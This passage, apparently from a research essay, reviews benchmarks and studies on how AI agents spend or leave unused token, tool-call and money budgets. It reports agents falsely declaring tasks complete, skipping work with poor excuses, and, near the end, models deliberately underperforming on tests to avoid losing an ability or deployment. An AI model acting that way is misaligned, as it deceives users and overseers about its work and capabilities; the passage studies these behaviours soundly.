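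Agents trained with three established methods, including PPO, unloaded the goods while the car was still low on the slope. Agents try many actions while learning, and every early attempt at unloading leaves less for the summit. The car sometimes climbed much higher afterwards, but by then it had nothing left to deliver, so the agent couldn't discover that unloading at the top earned a reward. One of the methods did better when the car started with more goods, but struggled to beat random actions when goods were scarce.

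Wang and colleagues addressed this with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states while resources remain. They multiply a measure of how surprising the state is by

$$\frac{I + \alpha}{I_{\max} + \alpha},$$

where $I$ is the amount left, $I_{\max}$ is the starting amount and $\alpha$ controls how much saving matters. If the car starts with 10 units of goods and $\alpha$ is 5, this factor is 1 when it still has everything and one third when it has nothing. On some tasks, their method learned from as little as a tenth of the experience that its rivals needed.

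The bonus should shrink as the agent learns to predict its surroundings, so it helps the agent find a good use for the goods without permanently rewarding it for holding them. These agents also started with no knowledge of the task. A language model that can read its remaining budget may not make the same mistake. But the experiments show that rewarding careful use doesn't guarantee that agents will learn it.

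### What the laboratories disclose

The table covers training recipes that developers have used and benchmarks that test finished models. A benchmark affects a model's parameters only if developers train on it or on similar tasks.

| Recipe or benchmark | Use | Scoring rule | What earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Training | Correct answer and format | Enough spending to solve the problem |
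| *DAPO* | Training | Correct answer, with a deduction above 16,384 tokens | Partial spending, usually below the threshold |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Training | Task rewards with a length constraint | Partial spending |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training | A different length penalty for each level of effort | Partial spending, by level |
| *HMPO* | Training | Correct answer multiplied by a reward for brevity | Thrift, if the answer is right |
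| Sun and colleagues | Training | Correct answer plus a bonus for unused searches | Thrift on easy questions, accuracy on hard ones |
| *INTELLECT-2* | Training | Task reward minus distance from a target length | Spending the stated amount |
| *DeskCraft* | Benchmark | Success within a step limit | Full use of a tight limit; enough under a loose one |
| *RSIGym* | Research environment | Research results under a fixed budget | Full spending while results keep improving |
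| *Vending-Bench* | Benchmark | Final net worth | Profitable purchases, with the rest of the money kept |
| *AutoVend* | Benchmark | Cash plus unexpired stock at cost | Profitable purchases, with little waste |

These rows show which kinds of scoring rule exist, but not how often training uses them. Researchers tend to publish a method because it is new, so length penalties may be more common in papers than in training. *DAPO* stated in 2025 that the public accounts of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 concealed key technical details.

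*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a rare partial count of training tasks. Of its 85,267 agent tasks, 59% involve search, 29% software engineering and 7% running code to solve problems. The other 5% are general tasks in artificial environments, such as the trip plan. Most of the agent tasks have answers or tests that a program can check, which suggests that outcome rewards are common in this part of the training. But the list leaves out reasoning tasks without tools. It also doesn't give each task's budget, how often the developers sampled it, or whether the length constraint applied.

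## How much reward is lost when resources are left unspent?

How much reward a saving policy gives up depends on the training tasks and on how the score on each task changes with spending. Benchmarks offer some evidence of how scores change, because researchers sometimes run one model on the same tasks with several budgets. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each percentage point of accuracy that a saving policy loses lowers its average reward by 0.01.

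Measuring the lost reward requires comparing runs of the same model that use different amounts of resources. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, with 85% fewer output tokens. That doesn't mean Opus 4.8 could have used 85% fewer tokens and kept its score.

### Puzzles at two prices

In late 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model at two levels of spending. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the model's scores on the first set of puzzles as 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000. The model made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the more expensive one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

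Leaving 99% of the money unspent lowered the score by 12 points. A policy would prefer the cheap run if it valued each $1,000 of leftover compute at more than about 0.006 of reward.

Two measurements don't fix the shape of the curve between them. If every tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount, that amount is 6 points, and saving a share $s$ of the larger budget costs roughly

$$6 \log_{10}\frac{1}{1-s}$$

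points. Saving 10% then costs 0.3 points, saving 50% costs 1.8 and saving 90% costs 6. The true curve may well be flatter at the top. In the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize writes that scores typically level off as a model's thinking time rises. In that case, saving the last tenth of the budget costs even less.

The gap on a given set of puzzles also shrinks as models improve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the model's scores at two levels of reasoning effort. On the original puzzles, Opus 5 scored 97.5% at both levels. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 set, it scored 90.4% at the higher level and 88.3% at the lower. Chance accounts for part of this 2.1-point difference, since the lower level also solved a couple of public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the higher one missed.

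Training doesn't necessarily drift towards small gaps in the same way. Developers can replace tasks that a model has mastered or, as in *DAPO*, skip them. The model sometimes fails the remaining tasks, and extra spending will still matter on some of them.

### When more effort costs less

A weakness of the Opus 5 comparison is that it uses effort settings, which control how hard a model reasons but don't set a budget. The amount a model spends also depends on how long the task takes. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, shows how much the effort setting and the amount spent can differ. It measures whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

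ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score and total cost at six settings, with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
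|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the Standard harness, lowering effort from max to medium reduced the score by 24.1 points and raised the cost by 84%, probably because a model that reasons more at each turn works out the rules sooner and then needs fewer turns. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

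With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, but running it with no reasoning effort still cost 35% more than running it at max. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher with fewer output tokens once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Better memory shifted the whole curve of score against spending, so neither result measures how much extra spending alone raises the score.

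By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that solves every game may be able to spend much less without lowering its score, but we would need its scores at lower costs to know how much less.

Passing work to a smaller model saves money more predictably. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points on its Intelligence Index at $1.04 per task. The smaller Terra scored 55 at about half the cost, and Luna scored 51 at about a fifth. These figures suggest that an agent would lose around 4 points by delegating to Terra and 8 by delegating to Luna. This is only a rough guide, since the index combines several tests and its points aren't units of reward.

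### A search agent that left most of its budget unused

Limits on tool calls give cleaner evidence, since researchers can count the calls. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent alternated between reasoning and using a tool until it gave an answer or reached its limit on either searches or pages opened.

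These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching:

| Limit for each tool | Accuracy | Searches used | Pages opened | Questions that reached the search limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | not given |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 13.95 | 1.31 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 0% |

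Lowering the limit from 100 to 50 reduced the score by 0.2 points, but the agent's searches fell by only 2% because it rarely used more than 50. Cutting the limit by 90% reduced the score by 2.3 points. Searches fell by 45%, and the total cost per question fell from 9.9 to 5.2 cents.

With a limit of 100 searches instead of 30, the agent made only 3% more searches, but its accuracy rose by a fifth, from 10.5% to 12.6%. The higher limit could help only with the 9.2% of questions that had reached the lower one. It would explain the whole increase only if the agent answered about 23% of those questions correctly after roughly five more searches each. That is nearly twice its success rate on all questions, although these questions are presumably harder than average. Some of the increase is probably noise, since the score at 100 has a margin of ±1.2 points over three runs.

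The number of searches also understates what the agent spent. Liu and colleagues priced each tool call at 0.1 cents, so calls made up about 1.6 of the 9.9 cents and tokens the rest. When the limit rose from 30 to 100, the total cost rose by 24%, far more than the number of searches did. Cutting the longest attempts would save more compute than the search count suggests.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, relied more on searching. With a search limit of 30, it ran out on 43% of questions. It used 24% fewer searches than with a limit of 100, and its accuracy was 9.0% rather than 10.0%.

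Liu and colleagues argue that most of the allowance looks worthless in these figures because the agents couldn't use it effectively. An agent would stop when it judged its answer good enough or got stuck, with no information about how many searches it had left. In one experiment, they replied to each proposed answer with a message saying that there was budget left and that the agent should explore other sources. Accuracy rose, then levelled off again as the agent made no more calls despite the message.

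### What knowing the budget added

The remedy was a short status report called Budget Tracker. The agent gets brief advice at the start on how to search with a large or small budget. After each tool response, it sees how many calls it has used and how many remain. The model gets no extra training.

At a limit of 100, showing the agent its remaining balance raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. At a limit of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 12.8% when it could see its balance. That is about the same as it scored at a limit of 100 without seeing it, with 40% fewer searches and at 31% lower cost. Cutting the limit by 90% therefore lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 1.8 points when it could see its balance.

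The gain was larger when Liu and colleagues also changed how the agent worked. Their full system, BATS, makes a plan, checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question, and decides whether to pursue the same lead or start again. It continues until it exhausts a budget, and then a language model chooses among the answers that passed the check. BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp with the same model and the same limit of 100.

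The reward gap compares a policy with the best use of the budget, so the estimate grows when a better use is found. The plain agent leaves 86 of 100 searches unused and scores almost as well as it does with a higher limit, but it scores 12 points below BATS. It had no later use for those searches and stopped too soon, but a policy that stopped at the same point to save them would have the same gap.

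Liu and colleagues also ran BATS with a rule to stop at the first answer that passed BATS's own check. A policy of saving resources would naturally stop there, because the work looks finished.

| Question set | Stop at the first verified answer | Use the remaining budget | Points lost by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 18.7% | 24.6% | 5.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 39.1% | 46.0% | 6.9 |
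| HLE-Search | 23.0% | 27.0% | 4.0 |

The check sometimes accepts a wrong answer, so making further attempts after an answer passes and then choosing among the answers adds 4 to 7 points. If the check were perfect, the agent could stop once an answer passed and lose nothing.

When BATS used only its first verified answer, its score on the Chinese questions rose from 29.8% with a limit of 3 to 37.4% with a limit of 200. That is about 4 points for each tenfold increase in the limit, not far from the 6 points for o3 on puzzles. The plain agent stayed at 30.7% from a limit of 30 upwards. BATS reached 37% at about $0.23 per question, while a majority vote over repeated attempts by a plain agent cost more than $0.50 per question for a similar score.

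### Tight limits on longer tasks

The search agents usually stopped well before their limits. In two further experiments, Liu and colleagues set limits too low for the agents to do all the work they needed to do. One used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 simulated customer-service conversations for a shop, from the benchmark τ²-bench. The other used Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. In both, a single limit covered all tool calls.

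| Task | Agent sees its balance? | Change in limit | Fall in calls used | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | No | 50 to 30 | 0% | 0 |
| Customer service | Yes | 50 to 30 | 2% | 1.8 |
| Customer service | No | 50 to 10 | 5% | 11.2 |
| Customer service | Yes | 50 to 10 | 21% | 7.7 |
| Programming | No | 70 to 60 | 5% | 9.8 |
| Programming | No | 70 to 50 | 14% | 26.2 |
| Programming | Yes | 70 to 50 | 17% | 14.6 |

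On the customer-service tasks, the plain agent averaged 6.6 calls when it had 50 available. Lowering the limit to 10 reduced the average by only 0.3 calls, but success fell from 59.0% to 47.8%. The loss evidently came from a few long conversations that needed more than ten calls, since an agent that runs out partway through a refund or an exchange hasn't completed the task. These conversations are too few to be visible in the average.

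Programming was the clearest case in which allowing more calls kept improving results. The plain agent solved 36.8% of the problems with a limit of 50 calls, 53.2% with 60 and 63.0% with 70, so it still gained about one percentage point per added call between 60 and 70. With the 70-call limit, it used 54 calls on average, which left few to save.

Knowing the limit reduced the loss. When the limit fell from 70 calls to 50, the agent that could see its balance lost 14.6 points and the one that couldn't lost 26.2, even though the first agent cut its calls by more. It could plan for the shorter budget, perhaps by reading fewer files before it started to edit. A policy that chose to leave 20 of its 70 calls unspent would also know in advance that it would stop at 50, so 14.6 points is the better guide to how much reward it would lose.

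Even then, it lost about 1.6 points for each call it actually saved. The plain search agent lost about 0.4 points for each search it saved under the limit of 10. The models and tools differ, but on these numbers a leftover programming call would have to be worth roughly four times as much as a leftover search to justify saving it.

### Stopping attempts that will fail

All these limits apply equally to every task, including those where more work would have led to success. A policy could save resources and lose less reward by giving up only on attempts it predicts will fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the savings from this for five models across box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse business.

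They recorded each model's attempts, then replayed them. At each turn, they asked the same model how much more of the budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. They then calculated what would have happened if the attempt had ended the first time the model answered "impossible".

Stopping there would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed attempts but lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 points. GPT-5.2 Instant, which gave up most readily, would have stopped 124 of its 215 failed attempts and saved 64% of their tokens, but it also wrongly declared the task impossible at 6.6% of the turns checked in successful attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 made that mistake at 2.2% of such turns, but would have stopped only 62 of its 169 failed attempts, saving 28% of their tokens.

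The percentages refer only to tokens used on failed attempts. If those attempts use half of an agent's tokens, the savings are 14–32% of the total. On the programming problems, lowering the limit for every task saved 14–17% of calls and lowered scores by 15 to 26 points. Giving up selectively seems to lose several times less reward for similar savings, although the two studies used different models and mostly different tasks.

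The estimate may be optimistic for live agents. Asking a model for a forecast at every turn uses tokens, and Lin and colleagues used replays partly to keep those tokens separate from the ones spent on the task. Making these forecasts while working might also change what an agent does next.

The savings also depend on how many attempts are hopeless. They were largest on the warehouse and software tasks, and close to zero on the search questions, where most attempts ended before the model could recognise a failure. The warehouse business has no natural point at which it succeeds, so the researchers gave each recorded attempt a cash target and resource limits, and made half of these combinations unreachable. The savings would be smaller on training tasks with fewer hopeless cases.

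### When saving raises the score

On some tasks, a model earns more reward by leaving part of its budget unspent, so the loss is negative when measured against full expenditure. Claude Opus 4 would have scored roughly 10 to 15 points higher on the counting questions that Gema and colleagues designed if it had saved the tokens it spent on longer reasoning. It would have lost nothing compared with the best use of the budget, which is to stop early.

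Such tasks are probably a minority, since the researchers built them to mislead. As resource use increases, reward seems to level off (as it did for GPT 5.4 Pro in *GIM*) more often than it declines. Once it levels off, saving the remaining resources sacrifices little reward.

### A range of gaps by kind of task

The table gives rough losses, in percentage points, for saving 10%, 50% or 90% of a budget. For puzzles the budget is money, and for agents it is the limit on tool calls. Where nobody measured the loss at one of these percentages, the figure is an estimate from the nearest measurements. For puzzles and search, the estimate also relies on the assumption that each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points.

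| Kind of task | Save 10% | Save 50% | Save 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning misleads the model | 0, or a gain | 0, or a gain | Unknown |
| Short service tasks with a generous limit | About 0 | 0 to 11, probably near the lower end | More than 8 |
| Puzzles and web search | 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Long programming tasks | Up to 5 to 7 | At least 15 | Most of the score |

The agent that stops at 80 of its 100 units and loses 4 points falls between the last two rows. An agent that saved a fifth of its budget would lose less than one point on puzzles or web search, and probably around 10 on the programming tasks.

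Lower limits can reduce scores less on other long tasks than on programming. On the desktop tasks in *DeskCraft*, cutting Kimi K2.6's limit from 100 steps to 25 lowered its score by 17.3 points, or half.

The main weakness of all these estimates is that they measure the return to spending in tests, not the reward lost by a policy that chooses what to save. A limit lowers reward on the tasks that need the most work, where a sensible agent would not save. Suppose an agent divides its budget equally between web searches and programming tasks and wants to keep a tenth of the total. It loses up to about 3 points on average if it saves 10% on every task, but only about 0.3 if it saves the whole amount on searches.

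A curve can also understate the reward lost by leaving resources unspent. If an agent uses its budget badly, its leftover resources look worthless, as the plain search agent's did until Liu and colleagues gave the same model a better method. These curves come from finished models on public benchmarks. A model partway through training may need more of its budget for the same task, or may not yet be able to use it.

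## Do current models hold back, and is it for the sake of later?

The search agent that left 86 of its 100 searches unused had no later task to save them for. Other agents also stop with much of their budget left, sometimes in ways that look like saving. The best-documented case involves the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition's account of adapting its programming agent to a new Anthropic model, reports that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to judge that its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Engineers call this context anxiety.

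### Wrapping up before the window is full

Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition's engineers told it to keep going at the start of the conversation, but that wasn't enough, so they repeated the reminder at the end of the prompt. They also gave the model a window of one million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, and it then behaved normally.

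Saving for later doesn't easily explain this result. Under the stopping rule, a policy that puts a fixed value on each leftover token would do the same amount of work with 200,000 tokens as with a million, but Sonnet 4.5 did more work when it appeared to have more room. A policy that kept only a fixed reserve for later could also behave this way, but unused room in a context window doesn't carry over to the next task.

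Anthropic's engineers saw the same habit in Sonnet 4.5. They first tried compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a conversation with a summary so the agent can continue. That didn't stop it, so they began starting a fresh agent with an empty context window and a handoff note from the previous one. The habit had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls these resets "dead weight" for that model. Users have still described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 agents that, when given very large tasks, skip parts of the work or stop before meeting a stated condition and give a poor excuse.

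Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes and summaries for its own future reference without being asked, and sometimes used more tokens on them than on the problem. The notes were about the current project, and the model wrote more of them as its context window filled up, when it would need them to continue the same task, so the habit only resembles stockpiling. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* encourages it with a suggested prompt that tells Claude to save its progress to memory as it nears its limit, and never to stop a task early to save tokens. The notes left out important details, so performance fell when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system.

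Developers sometimes want a model to wrap up, too. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a running countdown, so that it can report its progress before the budget runs out instead of stopping mid-action. Wrapping up does harm when the model misjudges how much budget it has left.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such worries accompany failure. It tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 12 disks take at least 4,095. All the problems fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models checked the reasoning for statements that the task was too much to finish. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up on these grounds in 73% of its failures and DeepSeek R1 in 66%, compared with only 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for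 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Models that expressed the worry overestimated how many tokens their answers had taken by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. Models that expressed it also had 15% lower accuracy, and when they did solve a problem, they used 54% more tokens than the others. Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a model on correct solutions that contained no such statements, which reduced the behaviour by more than half. The models had evidently been able to do more of the work than they attempted.

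The term *context anxiety* now also covers agents that summarise, or compact, their context long before they need to. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let agents decide when to compact. When told to consider this only once 85% of the budget was in use, most of them waited until about then. Without the instruction, the model Kimi first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and an Opus model at 16%. These agents kept working, so they weren't holding back effort, but they risked discarding information they would need. The habit may come from training, since developers train many models to keep their context short. It can't be very strong, because one sentence in the prompt moved Kimi's first compaction from 29% to about 84% of the budget.

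### Declaring the task finished

Some agents also stop early by wrongly declaring a task complete. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks for models that process images, an attempt ends when the model declares it complete or uses up its interaction budget. Models had fully succeeded in only 41 of the 279 attempts they declared complete. When Gemini wrongly declared a task complete, it had used a median of 19% of its budget, and a model called Jev had used 15%. The medians for Qwen, DeepSeek and Sol were 94–96%.

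The problem can grow with task length. *SkillHorizon* (2026) counted failed final answers in which the agent had completed less than a quarter of the work and left more than 60% of its allowance unused. These made up 2.4% of failed answers in the 64K task group and 47.5% in the much longer 1M group. An agent that stops after its usual amount of work, however long the task is, would produce this pattern if longer tasks came with larger allowances.

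In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), agents wrote programs to play games, from a small dungeon game to StarCraft II and Civilization, without being told a budget or deadline. An agent that saw its program solve the game usually polished the program for a while and stopped. Otherwise, it tended to stop after reading something like a habitual amount of new text, which depended on the model and hardly at all on the game. This was about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. Individual sessions still varied two- to threefold, and Huang and Xiao say the pattern doesn't identify a mechanism.

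A full context window can't explain most of these stops. Only 38 of the 330 plotted sessions ever compacted their context, and most ended before the context was long enough to trigger compaction. Stopping also seems to have sacrificed little reward. In the dungeon game, the strongest models' average scores reached 90% of their final level within the first 25% to 40% of a session. By the final third, almost all the gains were on test cases the program had solved earlier and then started failing. With so little left to gain, even a policy with a tiny $m$ would stop, but so would a policy that maximized only reward minus a small penalty for length.

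The agents had poor evidence for deciding when they were done. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that they ended themselves, their final check used no new test cases. They made 21 predictions of how their programs would do in the final exam, and 18 were too high. When Huang and Xiao gave agents fresh test cases partway through, the success rate of the finished programs rose by 12.4 points, and it improved in all nine pairs of sessions that ran to completion. At least part of the shortfall therefore came from agents misjudging their work.

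### Agents that spend too much

The same agents can also run for far too long. One of Huang and Xiao's GPT-5.6 Sol sessions on Civilization ran for about 190 hours and made about 50,000 tool calls before it was stopped from outside. Its program won none of its 16 exam games.

On very long tasks, agents may use too many resources more often than they stop early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), they ran out of time in 79% of unresolved runs and exited early in a much smaller share.

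*Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, from the finance company Ramp, describes experiments on whether programming agents respond to a token budget. GPT-5.4 had 50,000 tokens per task and saw a running count of what it had used. Across more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget, and token use barely changed. Scoring the agents on efficiency made no visible difference either. They could request a larger budget but never did in over 5,000 turns. When the software paused agents at the limit and made them choose, they approved more tokens for themselves 97% of the time if approval was the default, and 79% if the wording was neutral. The web-search agents that did better when they could see their remaining budget had also received advice on how to use it, which may explain the difference.

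Ramp then asked six models to decide whether another agent should get more tokens. In half of the 100 cases, the agent would have succeeded with more. A model scored 1 for approving a success, 0 for approving a failure and ½ for refusing, so it should have approved whenever the chance of success was above ½. The models saw a record of the work so far and made the right decision in 49–67% of cases, when guessing would get 50%. When Ramp gave them the probability of success for each case, all six were right every time, so their earlier errors came from misjudging how the work was going.

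Agents also overrun limits on money. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 units of money per task and tools that cost between 5 and 50 units per call. GPT-4.1 mini had the prices and its running total, but overspent on 32.8% of tasks. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, overspent on 12.4%. Liu, Tian and colleagues call models like GPT-5 nano overly conservative, because it solved only 59% of the tasks that were solvable within the limit. But their planning method raised that to 93% with the same model while lowering its average spending from 38 units to 29, so GPT-5 nano's main problem was how it spent the money rather than keeping too much back.

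In Lin and colleagues' replays of attempts that went on to fail, models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. In all 20 combinations of model and task tested, the models also tended to underestimate how much more they would need, which is the opposite of the error that accompanied context anxiety on the Tower of Hanoi.

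### Five possible causes

Penalties on resource use in training could teach a model to be brief even where nothing penalises length. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* reports that habits learned from such penalties carried over to new settings. Models penalised for exceeding a budget also kept more closely to budgets they hadn't seen in training, and did so on a new benchmark. A penalty that suits short tasks could also make a model stop too soon on a long one.

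A second possible cause is that models often do worse as their context fills up, and an attempt that overruns the limit may get no reward. If developers trained a model in software that ended the run when the window was full, the model would get more reward by finishing before then. It might then also stop early in software that can compact the context and continue.

An agent that misjudges its progress can stop too soon because it overrates its work, or keep going too long because it overrates its chances of success.

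Models might also imitate people, who get tired, wrap up their work and announce that it is done. But imitation alone doesn't explain why Sonnet 4.5 behaved normally when its context window appeared larger.

The last candidate explanation is concern for later, which predicts that an agent will save more when its leftovers have a use after the task. None of these studies varied whether leftovers had such a use. The overspending agents are only weak evidence against this explanation, since a policy with a low $m$ also uses up a tight budget.

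| Observation | Cause it favours | Bearing on concern for later |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 wraps up near its apparent limit | Trouble with long contexts | Against: it worked more when it seemed to have more room |
| Models abandon the Tower of Hanoi | Misjudged effort | Against: worried models used more tokens when they succeeded |
| Agents compact their context early | Training to keep context short | Little: they carry on with the task |
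| Agents without a budget stop at an amount typical of the model | Cost penalties, or the length of training tasks | None: leftovers had no stated later use |
| Agents wrongly declare a task complete | Misjudged progress | None, for the same reason |
| Agents ignore budgets or persist with lost causes | Misjudged progress, or training on success alone | Weakly against |

### What models say about waiting

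Economists measure how people weigh the future by offering them a smaller sum soon or a larger one later. Researchers have put the same questions to language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or between half and 30 times as much after a delay of one month to five years. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which an amount $x$ after a delay $d$ is worth

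$$\frac{x}{1 + kd}$$

for a discount rate $k$. Under this curve, value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If $k$ is 0.1 per month, a payment loses half its value in ten months but keeps 14% of it after five years. If it instead lost half its value every ten months, it would keep less than 2%. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, which suggests that they give considerable weight to distant payments.

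Many studies have found that people discount hyperbolically too, so the models may be copying them. When asked how it had made its choices, a model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated how a typical person would choose. A model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong, but this one is consistent with the models' hyperbolic discount curves.

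Studies disagree about whether models discount the future more or less steeply than people do. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of people, with $k$ below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. If the delay is in days, $100 due in 30 days is worth at least $87 to such a model and about $72 to a person. The two studies used different models and questions, so the disagreement needn't reflect a change over time.

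The answers can also be inconsistent within one study. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices didn't follow the expected pattern, in which a higher premium makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model chose the larger sum about half the time, and the order of the options influenced its choice far more than the amount did. Several frontier models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

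None of these models received or gave up any money, so their answers are stated preferences. A model could say that it would wait five years for $2,000 and still use every token it has on its next task. Rios-Sialer and colleagues more than tripled the odds that Qwen3-4B chose the longer-term option by adding a vector to its internal activations as it ran. Researchers could test whether this preference affects resource use by making the same change in an agent with a budget and measuring whether it leaves more of the budget unused.

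### Choices that cost something

In a repeated game, a model has to give up points now to gain more later. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round. But if the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, and one defection ends cooperation for good, then cooperating is the better choice when

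$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which means a $\delta$ of at least ½.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the probability that each round would be the last. When it was 75%, Gemini always defected, which is the best strategy in theory. OpenAI's model always cooperated, which lowered its score. Concern for later rounds can't explain this, because few were likely to follow.

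Models also differ widely in other games. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) found that playing ten rounds instead of one changed GPT-4o's choices, while Mistral Large mostly played as it had in a single round. *CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated games hardly depended on whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. With the payoffs above, cooperation is worthwhile at all three probabilities, so even a far-sighted player would have no reason to change. But among players who could see one another's reputations, cooperation was more effective when future rounds were less likely, which is hard to explain by planning ahead.

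*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) came closer to testing whether models save. An agent meets 60 problems of eight types and can build at most three tools. Each tool solves the current problem and every later one of its type, earning one point per problem. Three common types account for 85% of the problems, but the agent doesn't know which types they are. Waiting until a type appears a second time before building its tool loses one point, while building a tool for a rare type may leave the agent unable to build one for a common type, which would have earned about 17. The best plan is therefore to hold off on building tools at first.

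Wang and Xu posed the same problem in four ways, from choosing coloured balls to building working scripts. For each model, the table gives the share of choices it made the first time it saw a type, so a low figure means the model usually waited.

| Model | Coloured balls | Number problems, no code | Some code required | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
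| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

In the coloured-ball game, Opus 4.8 reasoned that it should gather more information before committing. With scripts, it wrote one for the first problem it saw and mentioned the budget only when it had nearly run out. All four models could save when the choice was abstract but almost never did so during real work. Wang and Xu used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller Qwen model to wait in the ball game. Its first-sight choices fell from 74% to 6%, but it got no better at holding back scripts.

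In all these games, the later points count towards the same total, so a model that cares only about its score has good reason to save. The games therefore test whether a model can plan within an episode, not whether it would give up points for something after the episode ends.

Tests of deliberate underperformance come closer to showing that models hold back for the sake of later. In some of them, a model reads that a high score will lead its developers to remove an ability or decide against deploying it, and some models have then given wrong answers on purpose. They gave up part of their score to affect what happened to them afterwards. But they read about the consequence in the test itself, and in some versions they were also given a goal that the consequence would threaten. A model that acts on such a warning might never consider what happens after its task without one. These models were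 also protecting an ability or a role, and had no unused resources to save for later.

### Changing only what happens to the leftovers

A more direct experiment would give an agent the same task twice, with the same budget and scoring, and change one sentence of the instructions. In one version, unspent units expire when the agent submits its work. In the other, they are added to the budget for a later task, which is scored separately. The researchers would record how many units the agent used and how often it passed. A habit of brevity, trouble with long contexts or a poor sense of progress should affect both versions alike, so none of these would explain why an agent saved more when its unspent units carried over.

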